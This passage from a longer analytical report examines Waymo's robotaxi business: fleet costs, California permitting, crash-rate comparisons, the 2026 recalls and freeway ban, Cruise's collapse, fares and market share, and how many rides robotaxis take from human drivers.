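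A fleet of 400,000 cars, enough for most US ride-hailing trips, would cost $50 billion, well over twice what Waymo raised in 2026. Spread over ten years, that is $5 billion a year, which Alphabet could afford if it remained willing to spend it. If each car lasts five years, maintaining the fleet would then take 80,000 new cars a year, at a cost of $10 billion. If the Mesa factory built 30,000 a year, the fleet would stop growing at 150,000 cars, because every new car would replace an old one. To sustain 400,000, Waymo would need at least two more factories of that size and carmakers willing to supply them.

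## Safety, recalls and permission to operate

Even if Waymo has the cars and money to run 20,000 robotaxis, it needs permission, which in the United States comes mostly from the states. California, Waymo's largest market, opened much more territory to the company in August 2026 but barred it from freeways in November.

### From testing to paid rides in California

Two agencies share the job. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the CPUC decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The steps, as the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) and the DMV's rules describe them, are:

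1. The company tests its cars with a safety driver, under a DMV permit.
2. It tests them with nobody at the wheel, under another DMV permit.
3. It may join a CPUC pilot and carry the public in these test cars, but only for free.
4. It applies to the DMV for a deployment permit, naming the places, roads and conditions in which the cars will drive. The DMV must be satisfied that they pose no unreasonable risk.
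5. It sends the CPUC a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders reach staff and what happens if someone hostile approaches the car. Once the CPUC approves the plan, the company may charge fares.

Since April 2026 a company must also drive 50,000 test miles in each testing phase, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This requirement is easy to meet, since Waymo's Californian cars cover that distance in a little over three hours and a newcomer with 20 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need 25 days. The company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe, which probably takes much longer than driving the miles.

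Few companies in California get as far as a permit for driverless deployment. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, six that have obtained one for driverless testing, and three that have obtained one for driverless deployment.

Each time Waymo wants to serve a new area, it needs both agencies again:

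| Area | DMV approval | Waymo applies to the CPUC | CPUC approval | Time at the CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before December 2022 | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 8 months |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 6 weeks |
| More of the Bay Area, including San José | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 8 weeks |
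| Wider areas of Northern and Southern California, and the Ojai van | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 6½ months |

The CPUC's 2026 approval came almost nine months after the DMV's decision. Waymo took more than two of those months to apply, compared with nine days or less in 2024 and 2025. The CPUC suspended the request at one point, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*. In May, the CPUC asked Waymo for more detail about children riding alone and about rider safety when something disrupts the whole service.

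On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

The approval lets Waymo charge for rides across 18 counties, including Sacramento and San Diego. It more than triples the company's service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robo-taxis across 18 counties*. Waymo had told CBS News that it would welcome its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, and it opened there in September. The wait for approval therefore delayed the launch by a few months at most.

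Californian cities cannot veto Waymo's expansion. San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled robotaxis could block its buses and trolleys, that Waymo would hurt taxi businesses, and that local governments should have a say. CPUC staff replied that these were policy questions and that their job was only to check the passenger safety plan. Fortune (2024) reported that officials in Los Angeles and San Mateo County had also opposed Waymo's 2024 expansion without success. The CPUC is reviewing its robotaxi policy in a separate proceeding, which could still bring back local control.

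### Arizona and New York

Arizona requires much less. Under a 2021 state law, a company that wants to run driverless cars must send the state a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with them. It must also certify that the cars can obey traffic law and bring themselves to a safe stop. To charge fares, it needs the same kind of permit as Uber, and Waymo has held one since January 2018. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, almost three years before it could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Phoenix remains the area where Waymo has driven the most driverless miles.

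A company can lose permission to operate suddenly, even where it was easy to get. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, near Phoenix, and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests within days.

New York has no legal route to driverless service. State law lets companies test self-driving cars only with a person at the wheel, which is how Waymo began testing in Manhattan and Brooklyn in 2025. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial service outside New York City, then dropped the idea in February for lack of support in the legislature. New York City has about 20 million app-booked trips a month, nearly 8% of a national market of 60 million a week. Any forecast that robotaxis will take over the whole US market therefore assumes that New York will change its law.

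### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's strongest argument for permission is its safety record. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
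| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes over that distance, where average human drivers would have had about 1,020. The count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, the type in which its advantage is smallest.

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties it serves. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. About a third of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury count to compensate. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes per mile.

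These adjustments make a big difference. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), did not use them. It found that human drivers had 1.49 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's cities from 2021 to 2024, less than half of Waymo's estimate of 3.77. In San Francisco the gap is wider, at 1.27 against 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards the dense streets where it drives most, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area.

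Yet the two studies report nearly the same advantage, because the IIHS researchers adjusted the robotaxi crash count instead. Until June 2025 robotaxi companies had to report even trivial bumps to NHTSA, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. About 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower.

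A deliberately harsh test compares Waymo's unfiltered injury-crash rate of 0.67 with the unadjusted human rate of 1.49. Waymo still has 55% fewer injury crashes, and 47% fewer in San Francisco. The two rates cover different periods, but the true advantage is almost certainly larger because the human rate leaves out unreported crashes.

Insurance claims provide a further safety check that does not depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which summarises work by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Compared with drivers of recent models with modern safety aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

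It is hard to look at all this and doubt that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on city streets. What the record says about other things is less clear:

- **Deaths.** At the human rate in the IIHS data, drivers covering Waymo's 271 million miles would have been in about six fatal crashes. The State Assembly paper counts two deaths in reports from all self-driving companies since 2021. Even if Waymo's cars had been in both crashes, a driver with an average record would do that well about 6% of the time by luck.
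- **Freeways.** The comparison leaves them out, and Waymo's worst trouble in 2026 happened there.
- **Good drivers.** The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) called it far too low a bar. Nobody has public data good enough to compare Waymo with taxi or ride-hailing drivers, the people its cars would replace.
- **Empty cars.** In 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was aboard the Waymo, so there were fewer people to hurt. This cannot explain the whole difference, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.
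- **Other companies.** Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. For the others, researchers can compare only the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does, and that leaves open how often they crash.

The IIHS results also vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 3% above in Austin, where it had driven too little for the figure to mean much.

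### The recalls and freeway pauses of 2026

Regulators acted against Waymo in 2026 mostly over problems that don't appear in crash statistics, such as robotaxis driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo finished installing a software fix on November 17, 2025, and filed a recall the next month. Wilson (2026) reported in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that the violations continued, and on November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents reported to the agency happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's registry entry on the case, *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

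In May 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because they could drive onto flooded roads. On May 18, some drove past ramp closure signs into active construction zones on freeways, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo stopped freeway rides and filed another recall in June. It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, after its California ridership had fallen that summer.

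The problem returned within months. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 9, three more cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo pulled onto the shoulder to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt in any of these cases.

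On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, for both testing and paid rides. The department concluded that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering places where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The order stays in force until Waymo shows it has fixed the fault. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, though the order covers only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

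At the end of November, Waymo issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One was for cars failing to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed. The other was for a problem with closed freeway lanes. Waymo has no repair for that yet, so its remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

Waymo's recalls are software updates, so it can usually carry them out while the fleet keeps working, an advantage over repairing millions of cars in garages. But its first fixes for problems around school buses and in construction zones did not end them, so a problem may continue for months after a quick recall.

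The DMV also has more ways to intervene now. Until April 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did either. Its new rules let it limit the number of cars, where they drive, their speed or the weather they drive in. The freeway order left Waymo's city service running. Now that regulators can choose a limited penalty, partial stops will probably become more common and complete ones rarer.

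### How Cruise lost its business

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, stopped operating its robotaxis entirely. On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission let both Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days, Cruise's cars blocked emergency vehicles, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The company halved its fleet in the city at the request of California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

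On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull the car over, as it did after minor collisions, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's staff met officials the next day. The DMV later complained that it had seen video only up to the car's first stop and had learned about the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to show the whole video and let officials see for themselves, but a bad internet connection interrupted it and nobody mentioned the dragging.

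On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Two days later the company stopped running driverless cars nationwide, and in November it recalled all 950 of them to change how they behave after a crash. Kyle Vogt, its chief executive, resigned. Cruise dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. It later paid federal penalties for omitting the dragging from its crash reports.

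Cruise resumed some testing with safety drivers in 2024 but never got its California driverless permit back. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It kept the engineers and technology to develop the driver-assistance system in its own cars.

The crash alone may not have been enough to end Cruise. A human driver caused it, and Waymo has kept operating after accidents of its own, including one near a school where a car hit a nine-year-old, causing minor injuries. Cruise had already annoyed the city, then lost the trust of the agency that controlled its permit, and its owner was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter. Teoh and colleagues, however, count the crash as one of two that were sufficient to shut down self-driving programmes, along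 with Uber's in Tempe.

### Why one event can stop a growth curve

Waymo's cars in California all run similar software under one permit, so an order that follows a few incidents applies to all of them. If an Uber driver ignores a road closure, the police deal with that driver and other drivers keep working.

As the fleet grows, such incidents become more frequent even if the software stays equally good. Waymo's 11 closed-lane incidents happened over 40 days, when its cars were driving around 4 million miles a week. That is roughly one incident every 2 million miles. At the same rate, a fleet 100 times larger, about the size needed for the whole US market, would have 27 a day. To keep the number of incidents steady, Waymo would have to halve its error rate every time its fleet doubled.

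How much stops delay a timeline depends on how long each one lasts. If Waymo's rides double every 11 months, but regulators or faults halt growth for two months each year, the doubling time becomes about 13 months, and reaching 60 million rides a week takes 7.6 years instead of 6.3. Pauses like the summer one have little effect over that period.

If an operator had a 5% chance each year of an event that ended its service, as happened to Cruise, it would have a 40% chance of such an event within ten years. The 5% is an illustration, and Alphabet is far better able to wait out a long suspension than General Motors was. But extrapolating from Waymo's ride counts sets this chance at zero, because Waymo's record contains no such event. A forecast made from Cruise's record in September 2023 would have had the same flaw.

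### Federal rules and cars without a steering wheel

States regulate driving, while the federal government regulates how vehicles are built. A manufacturer certifies that its cars meet federal safety standards, some of which were written for cars with a driver, a steering wheel and a brake pedal. Waymo's cars keep the wheel and pedal, so those standards pose little difficulty for the company.

Federal vehicle safety standards matter for Zoox and Tesla. A manufacturer whose vehicle doesn't meet a standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption, but the law limits exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA gave Zoox permission to demonstrate its vehicle in August 2025, and the company carried riders for free in Las Vegas for almost a year before it began charging.

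Tesla had registered 1,224 Cybercabs in Texas by early December 2026, which would fit under the exemption limit, but its Texas plant has equipment to build 125,000 a year, which would exceed it. To put that many on the road, Tesla has to certify that the car meets every federal safety standard or wait for the government to change the rules. NHTSA said in September 2025 that it would rewrite several standards that make little sense for a car with no driver, such as those on gear displays and windscreen wipers.

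Congress has tried for almost a decade to raise the limit. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, which would have allowed up to 100,000 exempt vehicles a year, but the Senate never voted on its own version. A new bill with the same name would allow 90,000, which is still below the capacity of Tesla's plant. A House subcommittee narrowly approved it in February 2026, and it has since stalled.

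### Campaigns for bans and human operators

Unions and taxi drivers have mostly failed to stop robotaxis through the agencies that issue permits, so they have turned to legislators. In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance that would require a human safety operator in every self-driving car. The Teamsters, a union that represents many American drivers, supported it. In California, the Teamsters backed two bills requiring a person aboard heavy self-driving trucks. The legislature passed them in 2023 and 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

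A rule requiring a human operator in each robotaxi would work much like a ban. If a Waymo gives 20 rides over a 20-hour day, an attendant paid $20 an hour would add about $20 to the cost of each ride, which is now roughly $11. A conventional ride-hailing trip would then be cheaper, because the driver is also the attendant.

Public opinion is partly on the campaigners' side. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a lobby group, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, but 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. This suggests that more people want the cars regulated than banned. The California State Assembly paper, which cites the poll, warns of a backlash if people come to see the technology only as a way to replace jobs.

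### London

Britain wrote a complete law first. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a national system for approving self-driving vehicles and licensing the companies that run them, which the government expects to have working in the second half of 2027. In the meantime, it planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026. Pilots in London also need the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority, which gives a local body the veto that San Diego wanted.

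Waymo announced in October 2025 that it hoped to carry riders in London during 2026. In September 2026 its service was still entirely in the United States.

The British act also sets a higher standard than the one Waymo uses in its safety comparison. Self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who raise the average crash rate. Waymo would probably still do well against this standard, but its published figures don't measure how well.

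## Prices, waiting times and market share

A robotaxi company with cars and permits still has to win riders who already have Uber and Lyft on their phones. Waymo won riders in San Francisco while charging more than Uber and Lyft and taking longer to arrive.

### What riders weigh

Last winter, Waymo's average fare in the San Francisco area was 12.7% above Uber's, so a trip that costs $20 with Uber would cost $22.54 with Waymo. A rider who tips the Uber driver $3 pays $23, which makes Waymo cheaper before counting the wait. Waymo also took about 2.6 minutes longer to arrive. For a rider who values time at $30 an hour, that adds $1.30 and brings the Waymo trip to $23.84. To choose Waymo, that rider must think going without a driver is worth at least 84 cents if they would tip the Uber driver, or $3.84 if they wouldn't.

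Many riders seem to prefer Waymo to Uber and Lyft. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, an investment research note, attributes Waymo's appeal to privacy and predictability, with no driver to cancel the pick-up, take a wrong turn, make small talk or expect a tip. In a 2025 survey by Obi, a company that compares ride-hailing fares, 70% of people who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber and Lyft. Those people had chosen to try a robotaxi, so the typical rider is probably less keen. Of everyone Obi asked, 42.7% would pay extra for a Waymo, up to $10 more.

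Fear has the opposite effect. Respondents worried most about safety, technical failure and hacking, though people who had ridden in a Waymo mentioned these concerns less often.

Trip time can outweigh all of this. If a trip to the airport takes 25 minutes by freeway and 45 on city streets, a Waymo that has to avoid freeways takes 20 minutes longer, and that time is worth $10 at the same $30 an hour. Few people will accept that delay for privacy, so Waymo's pauses in freeway service hurt it most on long trips.

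### Fares and waits

Obi collected 94,348 simulated ride requests in San Francisco and the South Bay between November 27, 2025 and January 1, 2026. Particle News' *Tesla undercuts on robotaxi price as Waymo closes gap* gives the main results:

| Service | Waymo's average fare by comparison | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | | 5.74 |
| Uber | 12.7% higher | 3.15 |
| Lyft | 27.3% higher | 5.14 |
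| Tesla | More than twice as high per kilometre | 15.32 |

For mid-length trips, Waymo quoted only 2% more per kilometre than Uber. The prices and waiting times are quotes from the apps, and nobody took the rides. The dates include Thanksgiving, Christmas and the San Francisco power cut that stranded Waymo's cars, so an ordinary month might look different.

The gap had been much wider in spring 2025, when Waymo cost roughly 30% more than Uber and 40% more than Lyft. It narrowed partly because Uber and Lyft raised their fares, according to Obi (2026). Waymo's average wait did not improve from its April 2025 level of 4.28 minutes, even though its fleet more than doubled.

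Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy* (2026) reports that the median US Uber ride cost $18.01 in the second quarter, 10.3% more than a year earlier, while Lyft's rose 7.1% to $14.99. San Francisco fares probably didn't follow this national rise. Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) list San Francisco and Los Angeles among the US markets where its prices fell most, so Waymo's premium in San Francisco may well have grown again.

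At the end of 2025, Waymo's fares were about 20% below those of UberX, Uber's standard service, in Los Angeles and at least 15% above them in San Francisco, according to Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Autonomous Vehicles Spotlight* (2026). Yet each robotaxi in Los Angeles gave about half as many rides a day as one in San Francisco. Uber has an interest in making its rival look weak, but the pattern makes sense. San Francisco is dense and rich, with short trips, and at busy times Waymo had more would-be riders there than it could carry, so a high price helped ration its cars. In Los Angeles it had cars to spare and needed a low price to fill them.

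Low fares achieve little without enough cars, as Tesla's service shows. Its average ride in Obi's sample cost $8.17, but Tesla had only about 170 cars in the area, each with an employee aboard, and riders waited 15 minutes. Tesla was probably losing money on the rides, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026), as Uber and Lyft did in their early years.

In June 2026 Waymo also began inviting some riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix to join a $29.99 monthly membership aimed at its most frequent riders, with priority matching, free cancellations and credits worth 10% of their spending (Popa 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). The credits alone cover the fee only for riders who spend at least $300 a month, or about 15 rides at $20 each.

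### Market share in San Francisco

Estimates of Waymo's share of the San Francisco market run from 14% to 27%, and much of the difference comes from the area each one covers:

| Date | Waymo | Uber | Lyft | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 0% | 66% | 34% | Rides inside Waymo's zone |
| End of 2023 | 1–2% | 63% | 35% | Card spending in San Francisco |
| End of 2024 | 22% | 55% | 22% | Rides inside Waymo's zone |
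| January 2025 | 14% | Under 55% | 31% | Card spending in San Francisco |
| June 2025 | 27% | Not given | Under 27% | Emailed receipts, probably in Waymo's zone |
| June 2026 | 15% | Not given | Not given | Emailed receipts, area not stated |

The claim that Waymo had caught up with Lyft by late 2024, with a 22% share in November, comes from figures for Waymo's own zone. Donnelly (2025), in *Waymo and Lyft now have the same market share in San Francisco*, points out that they include only rides that start and end in that zone, which excluded the airport. CleanTechnica (2025) relayed the same 22% from a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025) used card data and put Waymo at 14% of the city's ride-hailing spending in the first two weeks of January, less than half of Lyft's share. Both figures can be right, because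 Lyft also carried people to the airport and other places Waymo didn't serve.

The receipt figures come from YipitData, a research firm that estimates sales from emails. Its sample covers more than a million US email accounts a month and only paid rides, according to a chart note by the investment firm BOND. The sample therefore misses most foreign tourists, and a first Waymo ride is a highlight of many visitors' trips, according to The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025), which reported the 27%. Receipts and card data also measure spending rather than rides, and Waymo's fares were higher. If Waymo charged a third more than its rivals at the end of 2024, its 22% of spending would be only about 17% of rides.

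Waymo's market share appeared to fall from 27% to 15% between June 2025 and June 2026, but this is almost certainly an artefact of its expanding service zone. New suburbs add many Uber rides to the total and, at first, few Waymo ones. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian report on YipitData figures first published by Business Insider, warns that the area behind the percentages changed as the zone grew. Waymo's Californian rides rose by a third from September 2025 to June 2026.

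The 2026 figures are more useful for comparing cities. In June, Waymo had 15% of ride-hailing spending in both San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 16% in Phoenix. Its share had reached 16%, 17% and 19%, respectively, in the preceding months. The lower June figures are consistent with the freeway pause, which began in May.

### Robotaxis inside Uber's app

These share estimates don't work in Austin and Atlanta, where riders book Waymo's cars through Uber and Uber sends the receipt. Riders' preferences also have less effect there, because as of February 2026 Uber did not let people select a robotaxi directly.

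Uber argues that this arrangement serves everyone better. In the last quarter of 2025, it estimated that each robotaxi in Austin and Atlanta gave about 30% more rides a day than the average in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and that riders waited about 25% less. The claim is plausible because an app with many customers can find a nearby rider for each car more quickly. But it is hard to reconcile with the estimate of about 15 rides per car per day for all states outside California in September 2026. Either the cars in Phoenix and the newest cities gave very few rides, or those in Austin and Atlanta had become less busy as Waymo added more.

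Most of Waymo's growth is happening outside this arrangement. In *Uber Earnings*, an analysis for the investment research firm Morningstar, Szumski (2026) notes that Waymo increasingly enters new US cities alone. Uber expects to have 700 robotaxis from all its partners on its app by the end of 2026.

### Rides replaced and rides added

Waymo's market share doesn't show how many rides human drivers have lost, because some of its passengers wouldn't otherwise have booked a human driver. Suppose Waymo gives 100 rides. Without it, 60 of the passengers would have booked a human driver, 15 would have taken a bus or train, 15 would have driven or walked, and 10 would have stayed at home. Drivers lose 60 rides, and the ride-hailing market grows by 40. The replacement share, the part of robotaxi rides that would otherwise have gone to human drivers, is 60%.

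At that share, Waymo's 500,000 rides a week take 300,000 from human drivers, the work of about 3,900 full-time drivers instead of 6,500. The replacement share also changes how large robotaxi services must become before they take all of today's roughly 60 million weekly rides:

| Replacement share | Full-time drivers' work lost to Waymo now | Robotaxi rides a week needed to replace 60 million | Extra time if robotaxi rides double every 11 months |
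|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,500 | 60 million | None |
| 60% | 3,900 | 100 million | 8 months |
| 30% | 1,950 | 200 million | 19 months |

If robotaxi rides keep doubling, even a low replacement share (the share of robotaxi rides that replace rides with human drivers) delays the loss of drivers' work by less than two years. If robotaxi rides grow linearly, the delay is much longer. Compared with full replacement, a 60% share makes the wait two-thirds longer, and a 30% share makes it more than three times as long.

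### Evidence on the replacement share

Uber says robotaxis mostly enlarge the market. After Waymo's cars joined its app in Austin and Atlanta, Uber's total trips grew much faster in the areas those cars serve, which became some of its fastest-growing in the country. Between the month before launch and the second half of 2025, annual growth in first-time riders rose by 9 percentage points and growth in trips per rider by 3. Uber reports that its trip growth also sped up in 2025 in San Francisco, where it had no robotaxis on its app, and outpaced growth in the rest of the US.

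Faster growth alone doesn't determine the replacement share, which depends on how many rides there would have been without robotaxis. Suppose rides in a zone rise from 100 to 120 in a year, with robotaxis giving 20 and human drivers 100. If the total would have stayed at 100 without robotaxis, the drivers lost nothing. If it would have reached 110, they lost 10 rides, a replacement share of 50%, and if it would have reached 120, they lost 20, a share of 100%. Uber published neither the robotaxis' share of trips in its zones nor an estimate of growth without them. Some of its new riders may also have come from Lyft, which would add to Uber's trips but not to the market.

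Earnest Analytics' card data suggest that Waymo rides are replacing Uber rides. Uber customers spent an average of $189 with Uber in the quarter before their first Waymo ride, 7.2% more than a year earlier. Four quarters after that ride, they spent $174. But Earnest did not compare them with Uber customers who never tried Waymo, and some decline is normal in any group of existing customers because a few stop using a service each year.

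YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compares 268 established Uber riders who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never used it. The riders were in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix.

| Average per rider | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo adopters, all rides | 22.8 | 25.3 |
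| Others, all rides | 12.9 | 11.4 |

Uber trips fell by almost the same proportion in both groups, 13.8% among adopters and 13.2% among the others. Taken at face value, these figures imply that Waymo took very few trips from Uber.

The data are also consistent with a much larger loss, however. The adopters took 18.6 Uber rides each in the first period, so the other 4.2 must have been with Lyft. In the second period they took about 16 with Uber and 9.3 with Lyft and Waymo combined, which YipitData doesn't report separately. If their Lyft rides held steady, they took about 5 Waymo rides each and their rides with human drivers fell by 11%, the same as everyone else's, so the replacement share would be about zero. If they gave up Lyft completely, they took 9.3 Waymo rides each, and about 4 of those, or 44%, replaced rides with human drivers.

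Both results assume that adopters would otherwise have cut back like the rest. They may not have, since people often try a new service because they need more rides, and Earnest found that Uber customers' spending was rising before they tried Waymo. If adopters had otherwise kept taking 22.8 rides, the replacement share would be between 51% and 73%. The study covers only 268 adopters, all unusually heavy riders, so its data can't narrow the range much further. Around half seems the most reasonable guess, but a third or three-quarters would also fit the data.

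The share of Waymo rides that take work from ride-hailing drivers will probably rise as the service matures. Some early rides are for novelty, like a tourist trying Waymo for fun, and don't replace an Uber trip, but a regular ride home every Friday probably does.

Uber also reported in August 2026 that its share had risen over the previous year in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, both citywide and inside the robotaxi zones, but it gave no figures. Uber and Waymo could both have gained share if Lyft lost it, and human drivers would still get fewer rides if most of them work for both Uber and Lyft.

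### How fast the whole market is growing

Uber's ride bookings rose 20% worldwide in the second quarter of 2026 and 18% in the third, but these figures reflect changes in fares as well as trips, and they include countries growing faster than the US. Uber's US trip growth sped up in the second quarter, and trips grew about one and a half times as fast in suburbs and less dense places as in dense ones. Much of the growth is therefore in places robotaxis don't yet serve.

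A survey for the investment bank William Blair, reported in *The Mobility Stack* (Schackart, Brenczewski and Whitney, 2026), found that people who use ride-hailing every month took about 8.9 trips a month, up from 8.5 in 2025. That 5% rise is a rough measure of growth per rider and does not count new riders. The sample was only 282 people, and more than half of all the ride-hailing users in the survey said they had ridden in a driverless car, a figure the analysts did not believe.

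If the US market grew 10% a year, robotaxi rides would take 11 months longer to match its size than if it stayed flat, assuming the rides doubled every 11 months. If they doubled every 20 months, the delay would be more than three years.

### What a fare cut would do

Lower fares could speed up the market's growth. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which rides rise when the fare falls by 1%. Peter Cohen, Steven Levitt and colleagues estimated it from UberX data for four large US cities in 2015 by comparing riders who saw slightly different surge prices. They found an elasticity between 0.4 and 0.6, so a 10% fare cut would bring roughly 5% more rides.

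That is a response to the price at one moment. A lasting cut probably has a larger effect, because people have time to change their habits or give up a car. If E is the elasticity, the new number of rides is

new rides = old rides × (old fare / new fare)^E

If all fares in a market of 60 million rides a week fell by 30%, from $20 to $14, Waymo could still cover the roughly $11 it costs to provide a ride, but not its engineering costs.

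| Elasticity | Rides a week after the cut | Delay if robotaxi rides double every 11 months | Delay if they double every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72 million | 3 months | 5 months |
| 1 | 86 million | 6 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 122 million | 11 months | 21 months |

The delay is the extra time robotaxis would need to grow as large as the whole market. It is short at the elasticity Cohen and colleagues found.

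More recent evidence is limited. Uber found that trips in the markets where its prices fell most, including Los Angeles and San Francisco, grew much faster than in the rest of the country. It did not give the size of the price cuts or the growth rates, so nobody can calculate an elasticity. Both areas also hosted World Cup matches in June, which brought in extra riders regardless of fares.

Surveys are a poor guide to how riders respond to higher prices. In the William Blair survey, 64% of riders who thought prices were rising said this had put them off "a lot" or "a great deal". Yet only 4% of monthly users expected to ride less over the next year, and 57% expected to ride more.

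Human drivers may not get the additional rides. If only robotaxi fares fall, some riders switch from human drivers to robotaxis, and the replacement share could rise even as the market grows. Uber can cut its fares to keep those riders, which protects the number of trips its drivers get but leaves less money to pay them for each trip.

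## Why ride-hailing companies may keep human drivers alongside robotaxis

Even where a robotaxi ride costs less than a ride with a human driver, a ride-hailing company may want human drivers for a few hours a day. People request far more rides on a Saturday night than before dawn on a Tuesday. A company with enough robotaxis for Saturday night would leave most of them idle for much of the week.

Uber says that in the part of Austin where robotaxis run, demand on a typical Monday is about 45% of Saturday's, and at the quietest times of day it falls to about 5% of the week's peak. According to Sacra, demand usually varies by a factor of four within a single day.

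An idle robotaxi still costs its owner money, because it loses value, takes up depot space and needs insurance. A human driver who logs off costs the platform nothing. Uber therefore treats robotaxis as base load, the electricity industry's term for power stations that run all day, and relies on human drivers for peak demand. Uber wants investors to believe this argument, but the difference in idle costs supports its basic point.

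### How many robotaxis to own

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a robotaxi costs $100 a day to own and $10 an hour to run, and that a human driver costs $30 for each busy hour. A car that is busy for h hours a day costs 100 + 10h dollars, and a human driver doing the same work costs 30h. The two costs are equal when

100 + 10h = 30h

which gives h = 5. A car that is busy for more than five hours a day is cheaper than a human driver, and one that is busy for less is more expensive. In general, the break-even number of hours is

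h = F / (w − v)

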